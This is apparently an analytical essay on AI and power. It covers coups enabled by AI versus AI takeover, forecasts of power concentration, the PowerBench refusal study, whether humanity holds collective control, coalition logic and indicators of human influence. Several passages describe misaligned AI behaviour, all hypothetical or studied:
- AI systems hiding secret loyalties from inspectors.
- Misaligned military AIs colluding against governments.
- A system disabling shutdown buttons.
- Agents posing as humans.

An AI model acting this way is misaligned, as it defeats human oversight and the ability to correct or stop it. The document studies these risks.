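- A few people in a company or government could get exclusive access to capabilities that help with a coup, such as hacking or military planning, before anyone else could defend against them.

In a post introducing their report, Davidson and colleagues compare an AI takeover, in which superhuman AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, with a coup, in which the AI seizes power for a small group that controls it. They consider the two risks similarly important but coups much more neglected. Making AI systems obedient reduces the risk of a takeover but may increase the risk of a coup, because a coup leader needs systems that reliably follow orders. The report therefore recommends rules about legitimate uses of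 AI, technical measures to enforce them, and giving several parties the means to resist a coup.

A leader may not need a coup. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes politicians, possibly elected, who use AI surveillance and law enforcement to subdue any challenger.

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call a concentration of power extreme only if it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The second condition excludes a group that could dominate everyone but hasn't yet tried. Pettit would count that as domination already, so an evaluator who wants an early warning should record the capacity to dominate separately from its use.

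Some of the resources that could help a company acquire power are already concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But a large share of one input is far from control of a society. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1 per cent.

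Stead and Hobbs list five ways concentrated power could become entrenched. The last column of the table is about whether each could also leave AI systems in charge.

| Mechanism | What it removes | Could it continue with no person in charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary leadership | A leader's need for generals, officials or a board | Only if the leader stops directing the AI |
| Human redundancy | Everyone else's leverage as workers, soldiers and customers | Yes |
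| Entrenched superiority | Challenges from rival countries or companies | Yes, if AI systems maintain the lead themselves |
| Values lock-in | Change through a leader's death or a shift in people's values | Yes, and it could outlast the leader |
| Technological dependency | The option of doing without the AI | Yes |

Human redundancy is also central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A fall in ordinary workers' leverage is therefore a warning sign of both losses, and doesn't by itself show which is coming.

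### Forethought's estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

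Heads of government play a part in most of this risk. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes through a company's leader come to about 8 per cent, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government, which can see the danger and has the means to stop it. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) takes the corporate route more seriously. The leading companies are now only months apart in capability, but an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could give one of them unprecedented power. The disagreement is partly about whether a government would understand what was happening in time to intervene.

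The forecast's wide ranges combine direct gut estimates with the results of a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates, but more detailed. Breaking a question into parts can expose inconsistent beliefs, but small errors in the parts multiply. For example, if a route has four steps, each with a 50 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 6 per cent. Raising each step to 60 per cent roughly doubles the overall chance, to 13 per cent.

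The cut-off also excludes much of what the critics of gradual disempowerment expect. If 10,000 major shareholders controlled the future, influence would have concentrated enormously, but the outcome wouldn't count towards the 23 per cent.

Nor can anyone compare the 23 per cent directly with the risk of losing control to AI, because assuming that alignment is solved excludes the most obvious way for that to happen. A rough comparison needs two more guesses. Suppose superintelligence arrives, developers have a probability $a$ of solving alignment, and AI systems take control in half of the cases where they fail. Leaving aside any concentration in those failed cases, the two risks are

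$$\text{concentration}=0.23a,\qquad \text{transfer}=0.5(1-a)$$

If $a$ is 50 per cent, the probability of concentration is about 12 per cent and that of transfer is 25 per cent. If $a$ is 90 per cent, the figures are 21 and 5 per cent. They are equal when $a$ is about 68 per cent. If competition also forces people to hand over control in a tenth of the cases where alignment is solved, as it could on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, they are equal when $a$ is about 79 per cent. Two forecasters who agree about everything in Forethought's analysis can therefore disagree about which loss is more likely because one is more optimistic about alignment.

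### Whether AI models help people take power

Direct evidence is scarce, but researchers can test how today's models respond to users who want more power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) contains 576 requests for help with shifting power, set in workplaces, governments, families and elsewhere. The requests varied in how many people would be affected and how powerful the user already was. None specified a method, so models couldn't refuse because the method was illegal or harmful. Another 192 requests did not involve shifting power but were of kinds models often refuse, such as dark fiction.

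The requests went to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. A reply counted as a refusal if it did nothing significant to advance the user's goal, so partial help with warnings counted as help.

| Type of request | Who gains and loses power | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | The user gains and nobody loses | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | Somebody else loses and the user gains nothing | 14.5% |
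| Power grab | The user takes power from somebody else | 23.6% |
| Comparison requests | Nobody gains or loses | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs most often and self-empowerment least often of the three types of power-shifting request. The refusal rate for power grabs was 6 percentage points higher than the other two rates combined. The refusal rate rose from 13.8 per cent when one individual would lose power to 41.3 per cent when a whole society would. Martorell and colleagues found no such increase for the comparison requests, which suggests that models respond to something about the loss of power itself.

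That is some protection against concentration, but it has large gaps. Models still helped with more than half of the power grabs against a society. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1 per cent for the most compliant model to 35 per cent for the least, so a user can switch to a more compliant model. The user's existing power had no detectable effect within each type of request, although models were slightly more likely to refuse powerful users when the researchers pooled the three power-shifting types. A model that treats newcomers and dominant players alike does little to stop power from accumulating with those who already have it.

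Martorell and colleagues also rewrote the requests so that the user was an AI agent. The odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that shifted power and rose by 43 per cent for the comparison requests. Today's models therefore resist the transfer of power to AI somewhat more than its concentration among people. But the models relied on the agent to say it was an AI, and Martorell and colleagues note that agents could have an incentive to pose as humans.

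Models were also more likely to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others, whichever country had developed the model. But the effect was small, and refusal rates for requests against the American side and requests against the Chinese side differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

The test covers only a model's first reply, with its reasoning switched off. In a preliminary analysis of eight models, switching reasoning on lowered refusal rates. These rates also don't measure how much power is transferred, since a model's advice may fail. They are least informative about the coups that Davidson and colleagues fear, because someone who controls a model's training could remove its refusals.

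### How one loss can lead to the other

A small group that takes power through AI may not keep it. Suppose a dictator replaces a civil service with AI systems that make 10 million decisions a year. If he reviews 50 a day, he sees about 18,000 a year, or fewer than 1 in 500. A dictator with human officials can't review everything either, but rival officials have reasons to report one another's failures. A dictator who replaces everyone who could obstruct him also loses the people who might have told him that the AI systems had stopped following his instructions.

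Secret loyalties carry a similar risk. Building one means training an AI system to hide its real purpose from nearly everybody. If the training goes slightly wrong and the system also hides something from its builder, the usual inspectors won't find it, because the builder designed the system to get past them.

Rivalry between a few powerful governments could have the same result. Cotra expects every country's military to depend eventually on AI for protection against other militaries. If the American and Chinese AI systems were both misaligned, they might cooperate against the two governments, even with different goals. Each government would have concentrated military power in its own hands before losing it to them.

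Influence can also move the other way, because someone could learn to redirect an AI system that nobody directs. If the home insurer's board has stopped checking its pricing agents, an engineer who can change their instructions could gain control of prices across half the market. A legislature that fears losing control to AI could also respond by giving one agency control of the most capable systems, which would give a few officials the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

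Observers may struggle to tell which loss is happening. Hadshar, in *New 80k problem profile*, reports the objection that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, which would make the two hard to distinguish at the time. An experiment that changes the director's wishes and the model separately can help, but a ruler who has just seized power is unlikely to permit it. If 20 people seize control and then lose it to their AI systems, both losses have occurred, so forecasters should say whether they mean the first loss or the final one.

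### Rule by a few people and rule by AI

When humanity's whole future is at stake, even a modest difference between the average outcomes under dictators and under AI systems would matter a great deal. Someone who can't challenge a decision may not care which of the two made it, and Hadshar reports a similar view that either kind of rule would already have lost most of the future's value. But this treats all rulers as equally bad. One dictator might restore elections in old age, while another might use torture to stay in power, and AI systems could differ just as much.

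The case for preferring human rulers is that they share human needs and probably care about at least a few other people, while a misaligned AI system might care about nobody. 80,000 Hours also raises the possibility that AI systems that aren't conscious could gradually replace people, leaving nobody to enjoy whatever civilisation they built. A human ruler is conscious and would ordinarily die, allowing change.

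However, people who seize absolute power are likely to be more ruthless than most, and some rulers have enjoyed cruelty, whereas an indifferent machine would not act out of spite. If a ruler's values are built into AI systems that outlive him, his death may change little. Davidson and colleagues think that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI takeover. But an AI system that seized power would also be atypical of AI systems, since it would have overridden people's wishes to do so.

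Some people would choose rule by AI, provided it was benevolent. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and asks how most people would give their consent. Somebody would also have to judge the AI trustworthy and put it in charge. If a few developers did that alone, the handover would begin as an extreme concentration of influence. If a large majority agreed to it and could later reverse it, the AI would be closer to a delegate, and people would keep much of their influence.

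Teslo's concern about self-determination also applies when people live comfortably under human rulers. In an interview with Hadshar, 80,000 Hours presents a scenario in which voters grow rich and back whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Most citizens would have no more say than the contented subjects of a benevolent AI. Anyone who objects to rule by a benevolent AI because people don't govern themselves should object to rule by these oligarchs for the same reason.

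The number of rulers may therefore matter as much as whether they are human. *The value of moral diversity* argues that fewer powerholders probably means fewer value systems among those who shape the future. Diversity makes moral trade possible, in which people with different values each give way on what matters less to them. If one ruler cares most about preserving nature and another about ending poverty, both can get more of what they value than if they split every decision evenly. Rulers who disagree may fight, but on this argument, 25 rulers with different values could still be preferable to one, and several AI systems with different values might be preferable to a human dictator.

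The distinction is most clearly useful for choosing safeguards. Putting advanced AI under a single authority could make it easier to supervise, but would help that authority take power. Giving many groups their own systems makes a coup harder, but leaves more systems for people to lose track of. Requiring several independent bodies to approve changes to a powerful system guards against both losses if each body can inspect the system itself. But this requirement slows decisions, so it will be hard to sustain if a rival without one can pull ahead.

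## Whether humanity as a whole can be said to have control

A forecast that AI will take control from humanity assumes that humanity has some control to lose. Few people would doubt that a person or a company has some control. It is less clear that humanity does, because it has no single government, has never voted as a whole, and did not choose most of what has happened to it.

### The case that humanity never had control

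A sceptic could argue as follows.

1. Control requires a will. Eight billion people want incompatible things, so there is nothing that humanity wants.
2. Control requires somewhere to make decisions. Governments, companies and churches decide for their own members, but no body decides for everyone. Even the United Nations General Assembly mostly passes resolutions that its members are free to ignore.
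3. Control leaves a record. Farming, industry and social media changed how nearly everybody lives, but they spread because many people pursued smaller aims, and nobody chose the overall result.
4. Humanity has therefore never controlled its future, and cannot lose that control to AI.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On the emergence of history's reins*, supports much of step 3. People can plan a building or vaccinate a country, but market competition, international rivalry and the spread of ideas do more to shape the long run. For example, many people's taste for meat, combined with market forces, led to factory farms that many find repugnant. The essay also suggests that the modern world, with its nuclear weapons and changing climate, is probably not close to what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren.

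The computer scientist Edward Lee makes a similar point about technology. In *Are We In Control?*, Lee (2024) describes its development as a chaotic evolutionary process in which technology and society change each other, and argues that good outcomes would not be assured even if every deliberate design decision were ethical. Lee admits on Rorotoko, a website about books, that people who fear losing control of AI won't be reassured to hear that they "never really had control".

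Steps 1 to 3 contain a good deal of truth, but step 4 doesn't follow from them. Even if the residents of a village with one road have no council, no common will and no history of protest, they could still stop a mining company's trucks by standing in the road together. They lose that ability if the company builds a second road through the hills.

The historical record also suggests that humanity has had little control, rather than none. *On the emergence of history's reins* lists deliberate attempts to shape the world, including the abolition of slavery and the founding of the United Nations. Some succeeded, partly because of the people who pursued them, though all had important consequences that nobody expected. The essay attributes this limited control to people understanding the long run poorly, caring more about the short run, and struggling to coordinate. All three obstacles are matters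 of degree, so people's control over the long run can rise or fall.

### Groups without a single will

To support the claim that humanity has no will, the sceptic can cite two well-known results about group decisions. One is the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. Under the law, he owes them only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did he break its terms? | Does he owe damages? |
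|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. The defendant wins if the judges vote on the verdict, but loses if they vote on the two questions and then apply the law. Governments voting on an AI ban could contradict themselves in the same way. Most might think a system dangerous and most might think a ban enforceable, yet most might reject the ban because few believe both.

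The dilemma shows that a group may have no single view apart from the procedure it uses, so whoever picks the procedure can decide the result. It doesn't show that the judges lack control over the verdict, because the verdict still depends on what they think, whichever procedure they use. If Judge 2 came to think that the defendant broke the terms, the defendant would lose a vote on the verdict. If Judge 1 came to think that the contract was invalid, the defendant would win a vote on the two questions.

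The other result is Arrow's theorem. When there are three or more options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a single social ranking can meet all these conditions:

- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking, however people rank the options.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
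- No single person's preferences always determine society's.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose three countries are choosing between pausing AI development, slowing it and racing ahead.

| Country | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pause | Slow | Race |
| B | Slow | Race | Pause |
| C | Race | Pause | Slow |

Pausing beats slowing by two votes to one, slowing beats racing, and racing beats pausing. A chair who wants racing to win can hold the vote between pausing and slowing first, then put the winner, pausing, against racing.

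Arrow's theorem therefore rules out a method that always derives a coherent will from humanity's disagreements, but it doesn't imply that every disagreement is incoherent. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if voters can place the options on a single scale and each prefers options closer to their favourite. Country C breaks this pattern by preferring either extreme to the middle.

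The theorem also gives the sceptic little support where people agree. If everybody prefers survival to extinction, any rule that meets the second condition ranks survival higher, and fears about humanity losing control are largely fears about outcomes that almost nobody wants. A dictatorship meets every condition except the last, so a society could have a coherent will by following one person's wishes. Having a coherent will is therefore a poor test of whether people in general have influence.

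### Control as setting and reaching goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* answers the sceptic by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which doesn't require a central authority. A goal doesn't count if it would happen anyway, like the sunrise, or if achieving it is a matter of chance, like winning the lottery. The paper gives the field of mathematics as an example of a leaderless group with a goal. Its membership is unclear, but it pursues mathematical truths and finds them.

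The paper sets four requirements for control. The table illustrates them with an office heating system and with humanity.

| Requirement | In the office | For humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Staff choose a temperature and can change it | Governments agree the UN's Sustainable Development Goals |
| A control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening | A thermostat reads the temperature, turns on the heating and checks again | Scientists detect damage to the ozone layer, governments ban the chemicals responsible, and scientists check whether it recovers |
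| Requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with disturbances | The boiler can cope with a blizzard | Many institutions work in different ways, so they don't all fail at once |
| Alignment between goals at different levels | The heating and the air conditioning don't work against each other | National and commercial aims don't defeat shared ones |

The paper concedes that humanity has no central authority or formal list of aims, and that nobody designed its control loop. Shared goals emerge as billions of people argue, trade and imitate one another. The paper therefore treats control at this scale as a collective ability to set and change the goals that determine humanity's future. It suggests that the slowness of treaties and international bodies may be an advantage, because it gives people time to find out whether a new goal benefits them.

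AI could weaken any of the four. For instance, if thousands of institutions rely on a few similar models, they may all make the same mistake. AI can also affect which goals emerge. The paper cites a 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed shifted users' political attitudes, and the shift persisted after they returned to the chronological feed.

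The framework's main weakness is that it lets evaluators infer a group's goals from its behaviour. On that basis, humanity could seem to be in control of almost anything it does. One evaluator could call factory farming a success at producing cheap meat, while another could call it a failure to treat animals decently. To avoid this, evaluators should count only goals that people stated before the result was known.

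By that standard, humanity is much better at setting goals than at reaching them. Governments adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015 with a deadline of 2030, and the United Nations reported in 2024 that only 17 per cent of the targets it could assess were on track. Since a group can be in control of one goal and not another, it makes more sense to report results for each goal than to declare that humanity is or isn't in control.

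### What people could secure together

An alternative is to define humanity's control as collective ability, meaning the outcomes people could secure by acting together. This definition doesn't require humanity to have any goals. Amy Allen calls the ability to act with others for shared ends "power-with". Bales connects the loss of this ability with disenfranchisement, which is humanity's loss of influence over civilisation.

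The economists Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg gave collective ability a precise form in 1982, in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*. For every group and every set of outcomes, an effectivity function records whether the group can force the result to fall within that set. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, built a formal language on this idea, known as coalition logic. In symbols, group $C$ can secure a set of outcomes $X$ if

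$$\exists s_C\ \forall s_{\overline{C}}:\ o(s_C,s_{\overline{C}})\in X$$

Here $s_C$ is a joint plan for the group's members, $s_{\overline{C}}$ is anything everyone else might do, and $o$ is the resulting outcome. The group must have one plan that works whatever the others do.

*Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) points out that a group that can't bring something about may still be able to prevent it. A group can therefore be in one of four positions. The examples in the table are about whether at least one copy of a particular AI model is running.

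| Can the group make sure it happens? | Can the group make sure it doesn't? | Wang's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Full control | A company with the only copy |
| Yes | No | Positive determination | One of many people who have downloaded a copy |
| No | Yes | Adverse determination | A regulator that can shut down the only company with a copy but can't make it run the model |
| No | No | Full inability | One of that company's customers |

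A group can have full control over an outcome even if none of its members has any. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Neither can guarantee that the coins match or that they differ, but together they can guarantee either. If one player is a person and the other an AI system, neither controls the result. Wang proves that when one group has full control over a question, everyone else is fully unable to settle it, but a group can be fully unable to settle a question without everyone else having full control over it. People could therefore lose control over something without any AI system gaining it.

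Coalition logic also implies that all the agents in a model, acting together, can bring about any outcome that isn't already impossible. If people are the only agents, humanity had full control over every open question long before AI, including whether to fight the First World War. The sceptic will rightly be suspicious of this refutation, because it follows from the definition alone. The definition is more informative once AI systems count as agents, because people are then only some of the agents and may be unable to secure an outcome even if they all cooperate.

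Standard coalition logic makes three further assumptions: every group always has some joint action available, one group's choice never limits another's, and only one outcome is possible once everyone has acted. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) drops all three. These assumptions often fail in practice. Two countries can't both use the last batch of a vaccine, and no plan for a harvest can guarantee the weather. A practical measure should therefore require less than certainty, such as by counting outcomes that people could make at least 95 per cent likely.

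Individual scores can miss this ability, no matter how an analyst combines them. If nobody expects the villagers to join a protest, Heitzig and Potham's measure gives each of them almost no power to stop the trucks, even though together they could do it easily.

### Ten people and a shutdown button

Suppose ten people each have a button, and an AI system stops if at least seven of them press. Acting together, they can certainly stop it. If each of them instead tosses a coin to decide whether to press, there are 1,024 equally likely combinations. In 120 of these exactly seven people press, in 45 eight do, in 10 nine do, and in one all ten do. The chance of stopping the system is therefore

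$$\frac{120+45+10+1}{1024}\approx 17\%$$

If one organiser tosses a coin and all ten follow the result, the chance rises to 50 per cent, although each person is still as likely to press as not. The people, the buttons and the system are the same in all three cases, so the range from 17 to 100 per cent comes from different assumptions about how much people coordinate.

Treating each person's choice as a coin toss ignores what people want. A more realistic model of influence assumes that everybody wants the system to stop, but that each person has only some chance of hearing the alarm and pressing in time. The table compares the ten people with a group of 100 in which 70 must press.

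| Each person's chance of pressing in time | 7 of 10 needed | 70 of 100 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 0.004% |
| 60% | 38% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 65% | 55% |
| 80% | 88% | 99% |

In the larger group, raising each person's chance of hearing the alarm from 60 to 80 per cent changes the outcome from almost certain failure to almost certain success. A better alarm could therefore increase humanity's control more than any change to the AI system. The figures assume that each person hears or misses the alarm independently. If everyone depends on one network and it fails, everyone misses the alarm.

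Even people who hear the alarm may hold back. If pressing is risky and each person will press only if she expects at least six others to do so, the group can settle into everyone pressing or nobody pressing, and nothing about the buttons determines which. A group can be fully able to stop a system and never do it because its members don't trust one another.

Collective ability can also hide a gradual loss. Suppose the system learns to disable some of the buttons.

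| Buttons disabled | Chance of stopping it if everyone else presses | Chance if everyone else tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 17% |
| 1 | 100% | 9% |
| 2 | 100% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Under full coordination, nothing seems wrong until the fourth button fails. An evaluator should therefore report how many buttons the group can lose and still succeed. This margin starts at three and reaches zero one failure before the group loses control. The evaluator should also report how often the group succeeds in unannounced drills, which shows how well its members actually coordinate.

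### Blocking, reversing and ranking

Humanity might have a meaningful kind of control over its future if people can block or undo changes, even if they can't steer it. *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures* (Pauly, 2001) distinguishes what a group can maintain throughout a process from what it can achieve eventually. A veto lets people maintain something, such as keeping AI systems away from nuclear launch decisions. The power to reverse a change lets them achieve something eventually, such as returning a court system to human judges.

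The power to prevent a change and the power to reverse it don't always go together. A government that can't stop a company from releasing a chatbot may still be able to ban it a year later. A government may be able to prevent the release of a model that anyone can download, but it can't recall every copy afterwards. The power to reverse a change also has to be usable within a set time. If reversal meant training enough judges, and that took 30 years, most people with a case today would never benefit.

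These weaker powers largely avoid the problem of a common will, because people who want to stop something for different reasons don't have to agree on what should replace it. But a veto can't secure anything new, so people could block every AI proposal they disliked and still be unable to get a disease cured or a city rebuilt.

An evaluator can also make a weaker claim by not reducing control to a single number. They can list the outcomes that people could secure together in each situation, and say that humanity has more control in one situation than in another only if its list includes everything on the other list and at least one more outcome. The table shows three imaginary futures.

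| Could people, acting together, do this? | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down any AI company within a month | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grow and distribute enough food without AI | Yes | No | No |
| Eliminate malaria within ten years | No | Yes | No |

Humanity has less control in Future 3 than in either of the others. Futures 1 and 2 can't be ranked, because each offers something that the other lacks. Someone could force a ranking by deciding how much malaria matters compared with a food supply that works without AI, but the ranking would then reflect that person's priorities. Leaving the two unranked is more honest, though the method then can't produce an annual index and will often produce no ranking.

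A result from Wang reduces the number of outcomes an evaluator has to check. Suppose a town's residents can neither guarantee nor prevent people holding at least 30 per cent of its jobs, and the same is true of 70 per cent. Then it must also be true of 50 per cent, because if they could guarantee 50 per cent, they could guarantee 30, and if they could keep the figure below 50, they could keep it below 70.

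### When one person decides for everyone

None of these species-level measures depends on how many people take part in a decision. In coalition logic, a group can secure any outcome that some of its members can secure without the rest, so humanity counts as able to secure any outcome that a dictator can.

Suppose an engineer replaces the ten buttons with one and gives it to a single person. The ten people as a group can still guarantee that the system stops. If they choose by coin toss, their chance of stopping it rises from 17 to 50 per cent, because they no longer need to coordinate. A report on the group's control would show no change or an improvement, although nine of the ten have lost all their influence.

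The size of the smallest group that can decide whether the system stops does reveal the change from ten buttons to one. With ten buttons, it takes seven people to stop the system and four to keep it running by refusing to press. With one button, one person can do either. An evaluator who finds that humanity can still secure an outcome should always also report the smallest number of people who could secure it without anyone else's help.

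### Attempts at joint restraint

The best evidence that humanity can act as a whole is its response to ozone depletion. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* uses this response as its example of a working control loop for humanity.

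The outcome also seems to have depended on what people decided. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues estimated that without any controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Monitoring has also revealed at least one serious violation. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

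But CFCs were an unusually easy case. A few companies made most of them, substitutes became available, and no country's wealth or security depended on them. Other attempts at restraint have gone less well.

| Attempt | Shared goal | How others would notice a failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Phase out CFCs and similar chemicals | Independent measurements of the atmosphere | Nearly complete, and the ozone layer is recovering |
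| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Ban biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran a huge weapons programme |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Cut industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions | National emissions reports | The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012 |

The failures had different causes. Governments had no reliable way to detect a Soviet violation of the weapons ban. Under Kyoto, they could see emissions rising, but the treaty set no binding limits for developing countries, and national and commercial interests conflicted with the shared goal.

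Efforts in 2026 to slow AI development have mostly not progressed beyond discussing a goal. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, as Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggested that a company might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next, but he opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the leading companies write rules that suit them.

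The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

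An incident channel could become part of a control loop, but it relies on each side to report its own failures, much as the Biological Weapons Convention relied on the Soviet Union. The phrase "under human control" also does not specify which humans, so both governments could honour it fully while a handful of officials made every decision.

If the talks fail, that won't prove that humanity was unable to slow AI down, since the two governments may prefer to compete. Distinguishing inability from unwillingness would require a case in which both governments clearly wanted to stop something and tried. A small, checkable agreement would be a better test than a broad declaration. For example, each country could agree to delay one large training run by 60 days and let the other's inspectors confirm that the chips were idle.

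## Reporting influence at several levels together

Human influence has no standard set of measures. In their RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) found no widely accepted metrics for tracking how people lose the capacity to shape collective outcomes. Anyone who wants to report the influence of individuals, institutions and humanity together has to start with indicators built for other purposes.

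### What the existing indicators measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose economic, cultural and political metrics. Sorting them by unit shows how few measure influence itself.

| Proposed metric | Unit | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Workers as a bloc | Income |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Institutions | Delegation |
| Unsupervised spending by AI systems | Humanity | Delegation |
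| Popular content made mainly by people | Humanity | AI use |
| Relationships between people and AI systems | Persons | AI use |
| Complexity of legislation | Institutions | Whether people can follow the law |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security | Institutions | AI use |
| How far democratic mechanisms affect outcomes | Humanity | Influence |

The last metric is the most relevant and the hardest to collect. Kulveit and colleagues point out that researchers lack reference points for judging how well a whole society serves its members.

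AI use is a poor measure of human influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who have AI write all their code aren't necessarily disempowered, and suggests adding evidence such as interviews with the people who use AI in a given way. The website *Tracking AI Influence* has a related limitation. Its stated aim is to gather metrics of AI's influence over important parts of society, but even a perfect measure of that influence wouldn't show whether anyone directs the AI.

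*Gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, by one of Kulveit's co-authors, collects warning signs as news items. One item is Albania's appointment of an AI system, Diella, as a government minister. The government built Diella with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models. The title of minister doesn't show whether Diella's outputs follow the prime minister's wishes, a developer's defaults or neither. A list of such events can't show a trend unless someone also counts the appointments and decisions that didn't involve AI.

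The best data are on labour's share of income. In American businesses outside farming, that share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* (2026) gives a figure of 63.9 per cent for early 2000. In the third quarter the share was 1.6 per cent (a little under one percentage point) lower than a year earlier, according to *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, FRED.

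Labour's share of income differs under other definitions. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) divides pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy. The International Labour Organization (ILO) also counts the labour income of the self-employed, according to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026). The ILO found that global labour income grew by 53 per cent between 2004 and 2024 while productivity grew by 58 per cent, according to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024). Those rates imply that labour's share fell by about 3 per cent of its starting level, since 1.53/1.58 is 0.97.

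These figures show how income is divided between workers and owners, who are also people. A fall in the workers' share may mean that workers have lost bargaining power, but it isn't evidence that influence has passed to AI. The decline in the United States also began long before today's AI systems existed.

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) asks experts how political power is distributed within countries. Its equal access index runs from 0 to 1 and covers socioeconomic position, social group and gender, with data from 1789 to 2025 (Our World in Data, *Equal access to power index*, 2026). For one component, experts rate how equally wealthy, average and poorer people share political power, and a statistical model converts their ratings to a common scale (WeSISpedia, *Power distributed by socioeconomic position*). The index and this component measure how power is distributed among people,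 so both could stay the same even if AI systems took half of everyone's political influence.

Most existing indicators measure AI use or large groups of people. Surveys of agency and, more recently, conversation studies such as *Who's in Charge?* cover individuals. Far fewer indicators cover who makes decisions inside institutions, or what humanity could still do together.

Moon and Boudreaux's proposals would help to fill both gaps. They suggest recording which coalitions can decide an outcome, how small the smallest ones are, and how many of their members are human. They also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. In their model, the loss of agency ends with a single minimal coalition deciding everything. That coalition could be a dictator, an AI system, or everybody acting under a unanimity rule, so the report also has to give its size and membership.

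### Single scores

A single score for human influence can hide how that influence is distributed, though it would be easier to publish than a set of indicators. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers its 0-to-1 value for human agency only as an orientation, "not a calibrated scale", and leaves unresolved how people divide their influence and which decisions they can still contest. A score of 0.5 could describe a society where everyone has moderate influence, or one where a small elite decides everything that AI systems don't.

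*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) measures human influence on culture with the Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four parts, each between 0 and 1. This table uses equal weights for an imaginary country.

| Part | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention that goes to work made by people | 0.9 | 0.7 |
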